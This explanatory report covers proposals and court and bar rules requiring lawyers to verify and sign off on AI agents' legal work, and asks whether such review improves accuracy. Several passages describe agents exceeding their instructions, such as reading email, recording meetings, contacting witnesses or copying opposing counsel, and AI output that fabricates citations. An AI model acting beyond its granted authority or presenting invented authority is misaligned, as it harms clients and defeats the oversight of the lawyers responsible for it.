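# Requiring lawyers to sign off on the work of AI agents: how the accountability works and whether review improves accuracy

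## What it means for a lawyer to sign off on an AI agent's work

A sign-off is a named lawyer's approval of a piece of AI work before anyone uses, sends or files it with a court. Courts, bar associations and some researchers want to require sign-offs for legal work that AI agents do. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as search, email or a court's electronic filing system. Regulators have only recently turned to agents. California's supreme court directed the State Bar of California in August 2025 to address lawyers' use of them, according to the bar's *Agenda Item 6.3*.

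A sign-off requirement can serve two purposes, which its advocates often treat as the same. It can make someone answerable, so that a client or judge knows which licensed lawyer is responsible for a document. It can also improve the document, because someone who knows the law reads and corrects it. A signature more or less achieves the first by itself. The second depends on how many mistakes the reader catches, which can only be known by measuring it. The National Law Review's *Attorney Accountability Is the Missing Layer in Legal AI* (2026), which advocates a recorded "Attorney Approved" step in law firms' software, conflates the two. It calls an AI output that a lawyer has approved "a reliable artifact the firm can reuse confidently", but the software records only who approved the output and when, not how long the lawyer spent reviewing it or whether it was correct.

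### How an agent differs from a chatbot

Suppose a lawyer has until Friday to oppose a motion, which is the other side's request that the judge rule in its favour on some point. The lawyer pastes the motion into a chatbot and asks for a draft of the opposition brief, the written argument against the motion. If the draft is good enough, the lawyer edits it, looks up the cases, files the brief with the court and writes to the client. Even a bad draft doesn't reach the court or the client unless the lawyer sends it.

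Suppose an AI agent is told to oppose a motion by Friday and keep the client informed. It reads the motion, splits the job into parts, searches a database of court decisions, picks the cases to rely on, writes the brief, formats it to the court's rules, files it, and emails the client a summary. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes what developers add to a large language model (the text-producing model behind a chatbot) to make this possible. Planning breaks the task into smaller goals, memory keeps the context of a case over time, and tools let the system look things up and act. According to the survey, tools improve accuracy because an agent can retrieve a case from a database instead of reproducing it from its training.

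The same tools let an agent's mistakes reach people outside the firm. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on governing agents, contrasts systems that generate output for people to review with agents that send messages, run code and query databases with little human involvement. *Exposing the Risk Surface of Agentic AI in the Practice of Law* (Murray, 2026) lists risks beyond the familiar one of invented cases, including unauthorised acts, misuse of tools and leaks from the agent's memory. For example, if the agent copies opposing counsel on its email to the client because the address was in the thread, a lawyer could read the brief line by line and never find out.

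An agent may also do more than its instruction suggests. The Florida Bar gives an example in a proposed ethics opinion, which Robert (2026) described in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*. A lawyer gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage a calendar. The agent might then go through the lawyer's email, record and transcribe meetings, and notify the people it proposes to invite. The lawyer didn't specifically ask for any of these actions, and each carries its own legal risk.

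Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz (2025) point out in *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), that if an agent has some chance of failing at each step, longer plans succeed less often. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, an agent would complete a twenty-step job without error about 82 per cent of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because the steps of a legal task are not really independent. A badly chosen case at the third step, for example, shapes the argument at the sixth and the client's email at the tenth.

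For a reviewer, how errors spread matters more than the exact number. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, accordingly applies its rules to an agent's whole sequence of actions. Emailing a client is harmless on its own but much riskier if the agent has just read another client's file. In *Who supervises the system?*, Meyers and Adler (2026), writing from inside a large American law firm, similarly argue that lawyers now supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of an answer.

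### Review, certification, supervision and liability

The phrase "a lawyer must sign off" can refer to four separate things: review, certification, supervision and liability. Review means checking the draft brief against the cases it cites. Certification means formally stating, often by signing, that one has done this check. Supervision means deciding what the agent may work on, which files it may open and when it must stop and ask, and continuing to direct it after the brief is filed. Liability means facing the consequences of errors, such as a court fine, a client's lawsuit or the loss of the right to practise.

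A lawyer's signature, review and liability can each exist without the others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, lawyers filed citations that an AI system had invented, and the court sanctioned them. A lawyer had signed the filing, but the signature did not stop the invented citations from being filed. A lawyer can also review carefully, miss an error and still be liable. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, makes the lawyer "fully responsible for the work" whatever level of review the lawyer chose.

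The lawyer already answers for everything, so a separate approval mostly adds evidence. If an agent runs overnight in a firm where four lawyers share a case, nobody may be sure by morning whose job it was to watch it. A sign-off rule produces a record with one lawyer's name, a date and a statement that someone can later disprove if it is false.

Lawyers are the obvious people to sign off on an agent's work because regulators already have authority over them. A lawyer can lose their licence, owes duties to the client and the court, and can be sued if careless work harms the client. An agent has "no license to lose", as Meyers and Adler put it. Kraprayoon and colleagues write that agents in general may be more inclined to take risks because the prospect of personal liability or punishment does not inherently deter them as it does people. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for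 the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that a lawyer cannot delegate to AI the duty of candour, which is the duty not to mislead the court.

These are good reasons to think that a court can hold a lawyer to account, but weaker reasons to think that the lawyer will find the agent's mistakes. Legal training helps, since somebody without it would struggle to tell whether a case supports the argument that cites it. But a firm buys an agent largely to save hours, and a lawyer who has forty minutes to review a brief that would have taken two days to write will not know the case as well as someone who spent those two days writing it.

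### What the reviewer has to find

The brief can have two kinds of mistakes, which require different work from the reviewing lawyer. An error of commission is a mistake in the text, such as a quotation of a sentence the judge never wrote or a citation to a case that does not exist. Invented cases are the standard example of hallucination, which is AI output that presents something false as fact. An error of omission is something missing from the text, such as the appeal court's decision that controls the point.

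A reviewer can find a false quotation by looking up each quotation in the draft. A missing case is harder to find because the reviewer has to know about it already or repeat some of the research, and a rule that requires only a citation check will not reveal it. Other mistakes are harder to find than a false quotation but easier than a missing case. Liu and colleagues report that when researchers removed or altered key facts in tests of judicial reasoning, agents often failed to adjust their reasoning. A brief with that fault may cite only real cases and quote them correctly, but argue a dispute slightly different from the client's.

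Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The State Bar of California warns lawyers about a similar problem, which is that people tend to trust generative AI because it writes confidently and in a human manner, even when what it writes is false or incomplete. Agents may well make this worse, because a lawyer who has checked thirty of an agent's briefs and found no errors has some reason to check the thirty-first more quickly. Usually, doing so will cause no harm.

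### The five choices in any sign-off rule

No one could follow or enforce a rule worded only as "a lawyer must approve it." Its drafter has to settle five matters, and drafters who use that same phrase can settle them very differently.

One question is who signs. It could be the lawyer who appears in the case, a supervising partner, or any licensed lawyer, including one the firm hired by the hour who has never met the client. Any of them could lose their licence, but they differ a good deal in how much they know about the dispute, and so in how likely they are to notice that the brief has the facts wrong.

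The rule must also specify which work needs approval. It could cover only work that goes to a court, or extend to every email and calendar entry. Some tasks may be unsuitable for agents even with a lawyer's approval. Robert reports that under the Florida proposal, which the Florida Bar has not yet adopted, agents should never negotiate claims or take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before trial).

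The timing of review matters more for agents than for chatbots. A rule can require an approval gate, a point where the agent must stop until a person approves the next action. Or it can let the agent proceed and have a lawyer later read the audit trail, the stored record of what the agent did and who approved it. Later review is acceptable where someone can reverse the step. Kraprayoon and colleagues discuss "rollback infrastructure" for undoing agents' actions, much as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. A draft saved in the wrong folder is easy to move, but an email can't be undone once opposing counsel has read it, and a withdrawn brief has still been before the judge. In the running example, California's guidance would put a gate before the filing, because no document may go to the court without a lawyer's review and approval. The guidance also calls for human review and safeguards before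 an agent sends client information outside the firm.

A lawyer's check could range from skimming the brief to opening every case it cites or redoing the search. People disagree about whether it should also cover the steps the agent took to produce the document. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, written while the California rules were in draft, calls for an exception under which thorough verification of the final output would be enough. The proposal has some merit, because an agent saves little time if a lawyer must approve each search and each discarded paragraph. The article also predicts that some lawyers would ignore rules they found unworkable. Reviewing the final brief is the right way to catch false quotations, but it is a poor way to notice a search the agent never ran, and it won't reveal that the agent opened a confidential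 file along the way. Adding firm limits on what the agent can open and send would address much of this problem, though the lawyer would still have to look for missing authority separately.

Finally, whoever drafts the rule has to decide what counts as a breach and what follows from one, which might be a fine, professional discipline, a rejected filing or no specific penalty. The rule can punish any lawyer who skips the check, even if the brief is sound, or only a lawyer whose brief turns out to be wrong. The first version targets the checking itself but is hard to enforce, because nobody has a reason to ask whether a correct brief was checked. The second is easier to apply, but who gets punished depends a good deal on luck.

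### The proposal in *LLM Agents in Law*

In a single sentence near the end of their survey, Liu and colleagues propose that policy frameworks establish accountability mechanisms "such as requiring human lawyers' sign-off" when people use agents in real-life legal tasks. They separately claim that human oversight has been shown to improve accuracy, citing other works.

The proposal answers the first of the five choices in outline (a human lawyer) and only hints at the second. It leaves timing, thoroughness and penalties open. The phrase "real-life legal tasks" is also imprecise, because the survey's five areas for legal agents include both litigation and office work such as client intake, inbox triage and scheduling. Requiring sign-off on every brief is a modest demand, but extending it to every sorted email would be a different and much more expensive policy.

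The survey cites one source for the proposal, the field guide by Kraprayoon and colleagues. The guide covers the oversight of agents across the whole economy and does not propose that lawyers approve agents' legal work. It sorts possible measures into five groups: alignment, control, visibility, security and robustness, and societal integration. Two passages come close to the survey's idea. In one, the guide suggests, as an example of best-practice guidance, that agents should not carry out financial transactions above a set limit without human sign-off, though the human need not hold a licence. In the other, it suggests that law, medicine and finance may need "hybrid licensing systems" that certify both the human practitioners and the agents they employ. This would test the agent in advance, but the passage does not cover approving each piece of its work.

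The guide does support the general worry behind the proposal. It describes activity logs that would help hold users accountable for what their agents do, and it warns that responsibility for the results becomes harder to assign when agents act without human oversight. Liu and colleagues themselves added the requirement for a lawyer's signature. The guide gives no evidence that such a signature would work, and it describes most of the measures it collects as largely untested.

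## Court rules under which a signature certifies that someone checked the filing

Courts relied on lawyers' signatures long before lawyers had AI agents. A lawyer signs each document before filing it, and the court's procedural rules set out what the signature certifies. In 2026, several American courts amended those rules so that the signature also covers AI output in the document.

### How a signature creates responsibility

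Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in federal trial courts, requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading, motion or other paper. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. Whoever presents the paper certifies that it has no improper purpose, such as delay, that existing law or a serious argument for changing the law supports its legal contentions, and that its factual claims and denials have some basis in evidence.

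The signer certifies all of this only to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Rule 11 therefore requires a reasonable check but doesn't require the document to be correct. A lawyer who reads a difficult decision carefully and still misunderstands it has probably not broken the rule. But an invented case in a brief is close to proof that nobody looked it up, because anyone who did would have failed to find it.

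The US Supreme Court called the signer's duty personal and nondelegable in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Each signer remains responsible even when other lawyers also sign. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for one company had violated Rule 11 by signing filings with fabricated authority, though it released one of them from further sanctions. A court can find a violation without imposing further sanctions because it decides the violation and the penalty separately. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2025) set out this two-step inquiry in another AI case.

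Rule 11 also gives the signer some protection. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion and allow 21 days for the signer to withdraw or correct the paper. A judge who acts without a motion must first order the signer to explain. Any sanction must be no more severe than necessary to deter a repeat.

Under Rule 5 of the same rulebook, a filing carries a person's signature if it is made through that person's electronic account, with their authorisation and their name on the signature block. If the lawyer in the running example gives the agent a login and tells it to oppose the motion by Friday, the lawyer may therefore sign a brief without ever seeing it. The lawyer would then be accountable under Rule 11 for certifying an inquiry that never took place.

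The federal amendments now out for public comment do not change Civil Rule 11. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists Civil Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55. (The "Rule 11" on the same list is the criminal rule on pleas.) On the usual timetable, a change to Civil Rule 11 first published in August 2027 could not take effect before December 2029. Individual courts have moved faster with local rules. The Eastern District of Texas, for example, revised its AI rule effective December 2025. According to JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*, the court noted at the time that Rule 11 continues to apply however a litigant prepares a filing.

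### Four rules written with AI in mind

Rule 11 does not govern appeals, but the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has its own rule that carries over much of it. The court, which covers Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming, posted the rule on 20 November 2026, to apply from 1 January 2027. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations. According to a fuller account from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), the check must establish that each authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The agency also reports that the rule forbids filings meant to cause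 delay or needless cost and requires support in the record for factual claims.

Both accounts are less clear about which filings require the certification. They introduce the rule as one for documents prepared with AI, but describe a certification that could apply to any document. The September draft applied only where the filer had used AI, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. If the final rule has the same limit, a lawyer who does not know that a colleague used an agent for research would see no reason to certify the filing.

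The Tenth Circuit could already punish fabricated citations before its new rule. In December 2025 it affirmed a ruling against a litigant and, as an alternative ground, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misuse of generative AI (Tenth Circuit, 2025). InternetUA reports that the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing cases in which they had not. The new rule specifies the checks and, in addition to the usual penalties, lets the court treat the affected issue as waived, meaning that the party loses the right to argue it, or strike the document from the record.

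New York left more to individual judges. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161 of the state's court rules, in effect since 1 June 2026. Its statewide policy permits the use of AI in preparing court papers. An appendix contains a model rule that judges may adopt, which requires anyone who uses an AI tool in preparing a paper to review the paper carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Where a judge has adopted the rule, the signature certifies both that the review took place and that the paper contains no fabricated material.

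If a New York judge has not adopted the model rule, the older state rules still apply. Under those rules, a signature already certifies that a paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* reports that when the state's advisory committee on AI proposed Part 161, it described the proposal as applying existing duties to AI and said it created no new ones.

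Florida's signature rule covers every legal citation in a filing, whether a person or an AI produced it. *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2026), decided in May 2026, amended the rule so that anyone who signs a filing also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June 2026 and applies to unrepresented parties as well as lawyers.

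Florida's wording is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Signers represent that good grounds support the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but that qualifier does not cover their representation about authorities. Under a literal reading, a signer who checked every citation but missed a bad one has made a false representation, although the court may still decline to impose a sanction. Florida signers also represent that they have read the document, so a lawyer who let an agent file a brief unread would breach that part of the rule even if the brief had no errors.

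Connecticut's trial courts, by contrast, wrote their rule specifically for generative AI. Section 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, which took effect in June 2026, requires anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a document for filing to "independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI", as quoted in Mealey's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A companion amendment makes the signature on a pleading or motion a certification of compliance. Connecticut's rule is unusual in naming evidence, which New York's expressly excludes. It also lists products, including Google Bard, a name Google retired in 2024, and relies on the words "and similar technology" to cover newer ones. Connecticut's Supreme and Appellate Courts have since published their own AI rules, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers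 On Hook For AI Errors*.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the signer attests | Who may do the checking | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Any paper presented in a civil case in a federal trial court | After reasonable inquiry, the arguments and factual claims have a proper basis | The signer, who cannot delegate the duty | Whatever suffices to deter a repeat |
| 10th Circuit rule, as Henderson and РАПСИ describe it | Filings in an appeal, apparently those prepared with AI | A human verified that authorities exist, that quotations are accurate and that decisions support the arguments | A human | Waiver of the issue, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or affirming the ruling, monetary sanctions, the opponent's legal fees, professional discipline |
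| Model rule of the New York Unified Court System | Use of an AI tool in preparing a paper, before judges who adopt the rule | A careful review took place, and the paper contains nothing fabricated | The lawyer or party who used the tool | "Sanction or other remedial action" |
| Florida Rule 2.515, as amended by the Supreme Court of Florida | Every filing, with or without AI | The signer has read the document; the authorities exist and the citations are accurate | Not specified, but the signer must read the document | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, legal fees |
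| Connecticut Section 4-9, as quoted by Mealey's | Use of generative AI to create or edit a document for filing | Compliance with the duty to verify citations, authorities and evidence independently | The person who used the AI | Sanctions up to losing the case by nonsuit (for a plaintiff) or default (for a defendant) |

These rules differ in whether the signer attests to a check or to its result. Florida's item on authorities covers the result, so a court can establish a breach by looking up the citation. The Connecticut and Tenth Circuit certifications cover the check, and a judge may have to investigate what happened inside a law office to find out whether it took place. New York's model rule covers both. The difference hardly matters in the ordinary case of an invented citation, which shows that the result is false and strongly suggests that the check never happened. It matters more when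 a lawyer signs an accurate brief unread. That lawyer has falsely certified a review under New York's model rule but has not breached Florida's item on authorities.

### Whether a paralegal can do the checking

The Tenth Circuit's rule, as reported, requires a human but does not say the human must be a lawyer. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, is only a little more specific. Its *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification by "a person responsible for the document". Many firms would naturally give the job to a paralegal, a trained assistant without a licence to practise law, because paralegals have long looked up citations.

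A California appeals court rejected that arrangement on 10 July 2026 in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*. Law professor Eugene Volokh published long extracts from the decision at Reason as *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026). Del Biaggio's lawyer, Floyd, had used generative AI to add material to an opening brief during recesses in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify the new quotations. She had checked an earlier draft, but after a short exchange with him she believed he had already verified the additions. Nobody had verified them, and the brief went to the court with fictitious quotations.

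Floyd blamed a communication error. Justice Jeremy Goldman, writing for the court, answered that the plan would have been inappropriate even if it had worked. Floyd had said his office followed the State Bar of California's guidance on AI, but that guidance requires "a *lawyer*" to review AI output before it goes to a court, and Goldman italicized the word. He also relied on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California decision under which lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite and determine that those authorities support the argument. Floyd had never intended to read the cases he added or have another lawyer read them. The court thought being busy in another trial made it even less appropriate for him to leave the job to his paralegal.

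The court's reasoning also bears on accuracy. The invented quotations stated exactly what Floyd wanted to establish, and one purportedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier. Floyd had researched the same issue in the trial court and found nothing of the kind, which the court said should have been a red flag. A paralegal can confirm that a quotation appears in a decision, and may do so more carefully than a lawyer in a hurry, but Floyd knew how the earlier research had turned out and so was well placed to find the new quotations suspiciously good. That is a plausible reason to want the lawyer who knows the case, and not just any licensed lawyer, to read the authorities.

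The court ordered Floyd to pay $1,500. It also criticised him for withdrawing the misstatements only a few days before oral argument, more than three months after he learned of the problem. The ruling allows for paralegals, as well as the lawyer, to check citations. It ends by describing a duty to review personally "the principal legal authority on which his argument relied", which is narrower than the State Bar's guidance. As Volokh notes, the ruling concerns California, and a court elsewhere could read "a human" literally.

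### Disclosure and verification

Lawyers can comply with all four of the new American rules without telling the judge that they used AI. Some other courts require disclosure. Judge José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires filers to identify which portions of a document AI generated, name the tools and certify that they have checked all citations, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. Another federal district in Texas requires lawyers to certify their use of generative AI on a brief's first page, according to JD Supra. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, drafted a certificate with two boxes, according to the text reproduced on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Filers would have ticked one box to certify that no generative AI had helped draft the document, or the other to certify that a human had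 reviewed the generated text for accuracy and approved it. The court abandoned the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

Florida had several local orders of this kind until its supreme court replaced them with a statewide rule. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit required filers to name the AI program and certify that they had independently verified all factual assertions, legal authority and citations. The Seventh Judicial Circuit's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* (2026) required a similar statement covering quotations, paraphrases and legal analysis that AI had drafted. Under that order, a judge could punish a filing for AI errors or merely for lacking the statement. The state supreme court called such orders reasonable but objected to the patchwork they created, and it barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.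 The statewide rule is simpler but covers less. The signer represents that the authorities exist and are accurately cited, but vouches for AI's paraphrases and analysis only through the general statement that good grounds support the document.

The main argument against requiring lawyers to disclose AI use is that it adds nothing to the signer's existing duties. New York gives this reason in Part 161 for not requiring disclosure, and Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that courts punished AI misconduct in *Mata* and in Colorado without any labelling requirement. *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023), an early article on individual judges' AI orders, added that these orders would confuse lawyers, raise costs and discourage appropriate uses of AI. It recommended court-wide local rules, adopted after public comment.

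Disclosing AI use can still help a judge or opponent with limited time decide which filings to check first, but only while AI-assisted filings are uncommon. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1 per cent of text as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18 per cent in 2026. If most briefs eventually carry the same disclosure, it will no longer help readers choose among them.

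Disclosure also requires a workable definition of AI. The Fifteenth Circuit's order listed spelling checkers and the research service Westlaw Precision as examples of traditional or non-AI tools, but Williams observes that the research platforms lawyers use daily now include generative AI. When a lawyer uses an agent, it can be hard to tell which portions AI generated. If the agent chose the cases and the lawyer wrote every sentence about them, a statement that no AI drafted the text would be true but rather misleading.

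The Santa Clara County Superior Court's *General Court and Administration Local Rules*, in California, require everyone who submits AI-assisted material to review it, but require disclosure of AI-produced text, recordings or images only in *ex parte* material, which one side puts to the judge without the usual chance for the other to respond. Requiring disclosure there seems sensible, because the opponent who would normally catch a false citation may not be present. Under New York's proposed policy, a judge could still ask about AI use after the filing, according to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*.

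Courts outside the United States have divided in much the same way. Canada's Federal Court, in a notice updated in May 2024, requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content. It exempts AI that only suggests changes to a person's own draft. In Australia, the Supreme Court of New South Wales issued a practice note that took effect in February 2025. It prohibits using generative AI for the content of affidavits and witness statements, which are supposed to be a witness's own account. It allows AI for written legal submissions, but the author must state in the document that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant, and may not rely solely on a generative AI tool to verify this. A lawyer therefore can't just have a second agent check the first and call the result verified.

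### Where the signature stops

In the running example, the court's rules cover the brief but not the agent's email to the client, even if the email misstates the client's chances. They also would not cover a contract or a letter of advice that the agent drafted for the same client. New York's model rule covers papers served on another party in a case as well as those filed with the court. Rule 11 excludes discovery, the exchange of documents and information before trial, where a separate rule governs signatures. Much legal work never comes before a judge, so a firm could comply with every rule in the table without having a lawyer review most of what its agents produce.

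Courts do not routinely test a signer's claim to have checked a filing. Connecticut's rule states that neither the court nor its clerk has to review documents for compliance. In *Del Biaggio*, the opposing side found the false quotations, but a weaker or less attentive opponent might have missed them. Williams finds that New York's rules and guidelines treat careful human review as sufficient protection without evidence of how often such review catches mistakes.

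The certifications also concentrate on what is easiest to look up. Williams considers citation checking a defined task for which lawyers already have adequate tools. None of the rules in the table requires the signer to certify that the search for authorities was complete. Lawyers have a professional duty to tell a court about adverse controlling authority, but under the American Bar Association's model rules it covers only authority they know about. Williams reports that a New York judge called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. A lawyer who confirmed that every case in such a brief is real could still truthfully make the certification in New York's model rule.

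## Conduct rules on which agent actions need a lawyer's approval

The rules of professional conduct apply to the agent's email to the client, although court rules do not. Each American state has its own conduct rules, usually adapted from the American Bar Association's Model Rules. They cover advice, contracts and negotiations as well as litigation, and a lawyer who breaks them can face discipline.

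### Duties that cover all of a lawyer's work

Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary" to represent the client. Under a comment on the rule, lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. A lawyer who lets an agent email a client an estimate of the client's chances, with no idea whether the estimate is sound, has probably breached this duty even if the email never comes before a judge.

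Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place so that its lawyers follow the conduct rules, and a lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer has a similar duty. Rule 5.3 takes the same approach to people without a law licence, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Supervisors are responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it while they could still limit the harm and did nothing. The rules therefore don't require a lawyer to sign off on every letter, and a partner who trusts a good paralegal to confirm meeting times without asking first is complying with them.

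It is less clear that Rule 5.3 covers software. In 2012 the American Bar Association changed the rule's title from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to a tool, but the text still refers to a person's conduct. The State Bar of California avoids this problem by placing the supervision of "technological agents" under the duty of competence, in a footnote to its practical guidance.

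Rule 5.5 prohibits lawyers from practising where they have no licence and from helping anyone else to do so. A comment to the rule lets them delegate work to assistants as long as they supervise it and remain responsible for it. An agent that advises clients without a lawyer looks much like an unlicensed practitioner, however good the advice. The ban on unauthorised practice is therefore a reason to require a lawyer's approval even where approval would not make the work more accurate.

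### Opinion 512 and testing the tool first

The American Bar Association applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because each state enforces its own rules. Under the opinion, how much checking competence requires depends on the AI tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less if the tool was built for legal work, or the lawyer has used it enough to have good reason to trust it. But the opinion says lawyers must not leave any AI tool on its own to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do other work that needs a lawyer's personal judgment.

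The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts. The lawyer need not read all of them if an earlier test on a smaller set, checked by hand, showed that the summaries were accurate. The opinion does not specify how large the test should be. If the lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), assuming the contracts are similar and the mistakes independent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 summaries without a mistake.

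Earlier tests are a weaker guide to an agent's work because an agent plans its own steps. It may write good briefs opposing forty motions and then, on the forty-first, find a witness's email address in the file and write to the witness. The forty briefs are some evidence about the quality of the next brief, but hardly any about an action the agent had no occasion to take before.

### What California, Florida and New York tell lawyers about agents

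California's 2026 guidance addresses agents directly. Lawyers must not deploy them in a way that lets them "make substantive legal determinations, communicate legal advice, prepare and file pleadings" or otherwise act as a representative "without meaningful lawyer supervision and review", though the guidance does not define "meaningful". Its rules for courts are stricter. Lawyers must not let AI systems file documents autonomously, communicate with the court or make representations on the lawyer's behalf.

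The guidance also requires different approvers for different actions. A lawyer must approve a court filing. Sending client information outside the firm requires "human review", so a paralegal could presumably approve an email that forwards documents to an expert witness. The email in the running example tells the client what the brief argues and probably how strong the argument is. That is legal advice, so a lawyer should approve it.

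One much broader sentence in the guidance makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". An agent makes a decision whenever it discards a search result or deletes a paragraph, and no lawyer could approve every one. Other passages adjust the duty to suit the system. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), the staff report that presented the guidance to the bar's board, summarises its principle as stronger oversight for greater autonomy. The sensible reading is probably that a lawyer answers for all of an agent's decisions but personally approves only some of them, though the broader sentence does not make that distinction.

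The court in *Del Biaggio* relied on the guidance when it criticised Floyd, although the guidance is not a disciplinary rule. From 1 January 2027, California lawyers will also have to follow a statute, Senate Bill 574. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*, reports that it prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI and requires reasonable steps to verify the AI's output. For court papers, the lawyer must personally verify every citation. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that this includes citations from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief. The firm reads the ban on delegation as allowing AI to help with research, drafting and correspondence, provided that lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgment.

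The Florida Bar's proposed opinion would entirely exclude agents from depositions, negotiations and anything that calls for the lawyer's own judgment, as Robert reports. Read broadly, the last category would stop the agent in the running example from choosing which cases to rely on, which would leave it little to do. The proposal also recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program. A lawyer's approval of the first email would not be enough for this, because the client may reply and the agent may answer. A committee of the bar was due to vote on the proposal in the second week of December 2026, with a final vote likely in the spring. Even if adopted, the opinion would be persuasive but not binding, like *Opinion 24-1* (2024), the Florida Bar's earlier advisory opinion on generative AI.

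New York's lawyers have had guidance on agents since 31 October 2026, when the New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The 96-page document covers agents in its guidelines on supervision, alongside the duties of managers and junior lawyers. Guideline 9D covers "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" together. Guideline 9E is titled "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act", which suggests that it covers the permissions a lawyer gives an agent as well as the text the agent produces. A separate guideline deals with unauthorised practice. The association's stated aims include keeping legal decisions "in human hands", according to *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* (Katz, 2026).

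These guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules, as Captain Compliance's *New York Bar Tells Lawyers* (2026) notes. The association is a voluntary body and does not discipline anyone, unlike the State Bar of California, which licenses lawyers and prosecutes misconduct. A New York lawyer whose agent sends a client bad advice would face a complaint under the existing rules on competence and supervision, and the guidelines would at most help show what a careful lawyer would have done. A committee of the New York City Bar Association wants a national framework inside the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. That would give states a common text, but each state would still have to adopt it.

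### The objection that strict verification defeats the purpose

California is also trying to write AI into its conduct rules but has had difficulty with the wording. In March 2026 a State Bar committee proposed a comment on the competence rule that would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. The most demanding part is in the headline of LawNext's article, *California bar proposes rule requiring lawyers to verify every AI output* (2026).

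Joe Stephens, who works for a company that supplies litigators with tools and services, criticizes that wording in the Daily Journal column on the draft rules' "blind spot" for agents. Stephens argues that the duty fails on either reading. If "output" means only the final document, the lawyer may miss mistakes in the reasoning behind it. If it means everything the agent produced while working, the lawyer has to retrace the agent's work by hand. Stephens predicts that agents would then remain legal but stop being worth the money. Stephens also thinks firms with offices in several states would probably apply California's standard everywhere.

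Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to write a brief that would take a lawyer 16 hours. At three minutes a step, checking every step would take ten hours, and the lawyer would still have to read the finished brief carefully. Much of the ten hours would go on searches that found nothing useful and sentences the agent later deleted.

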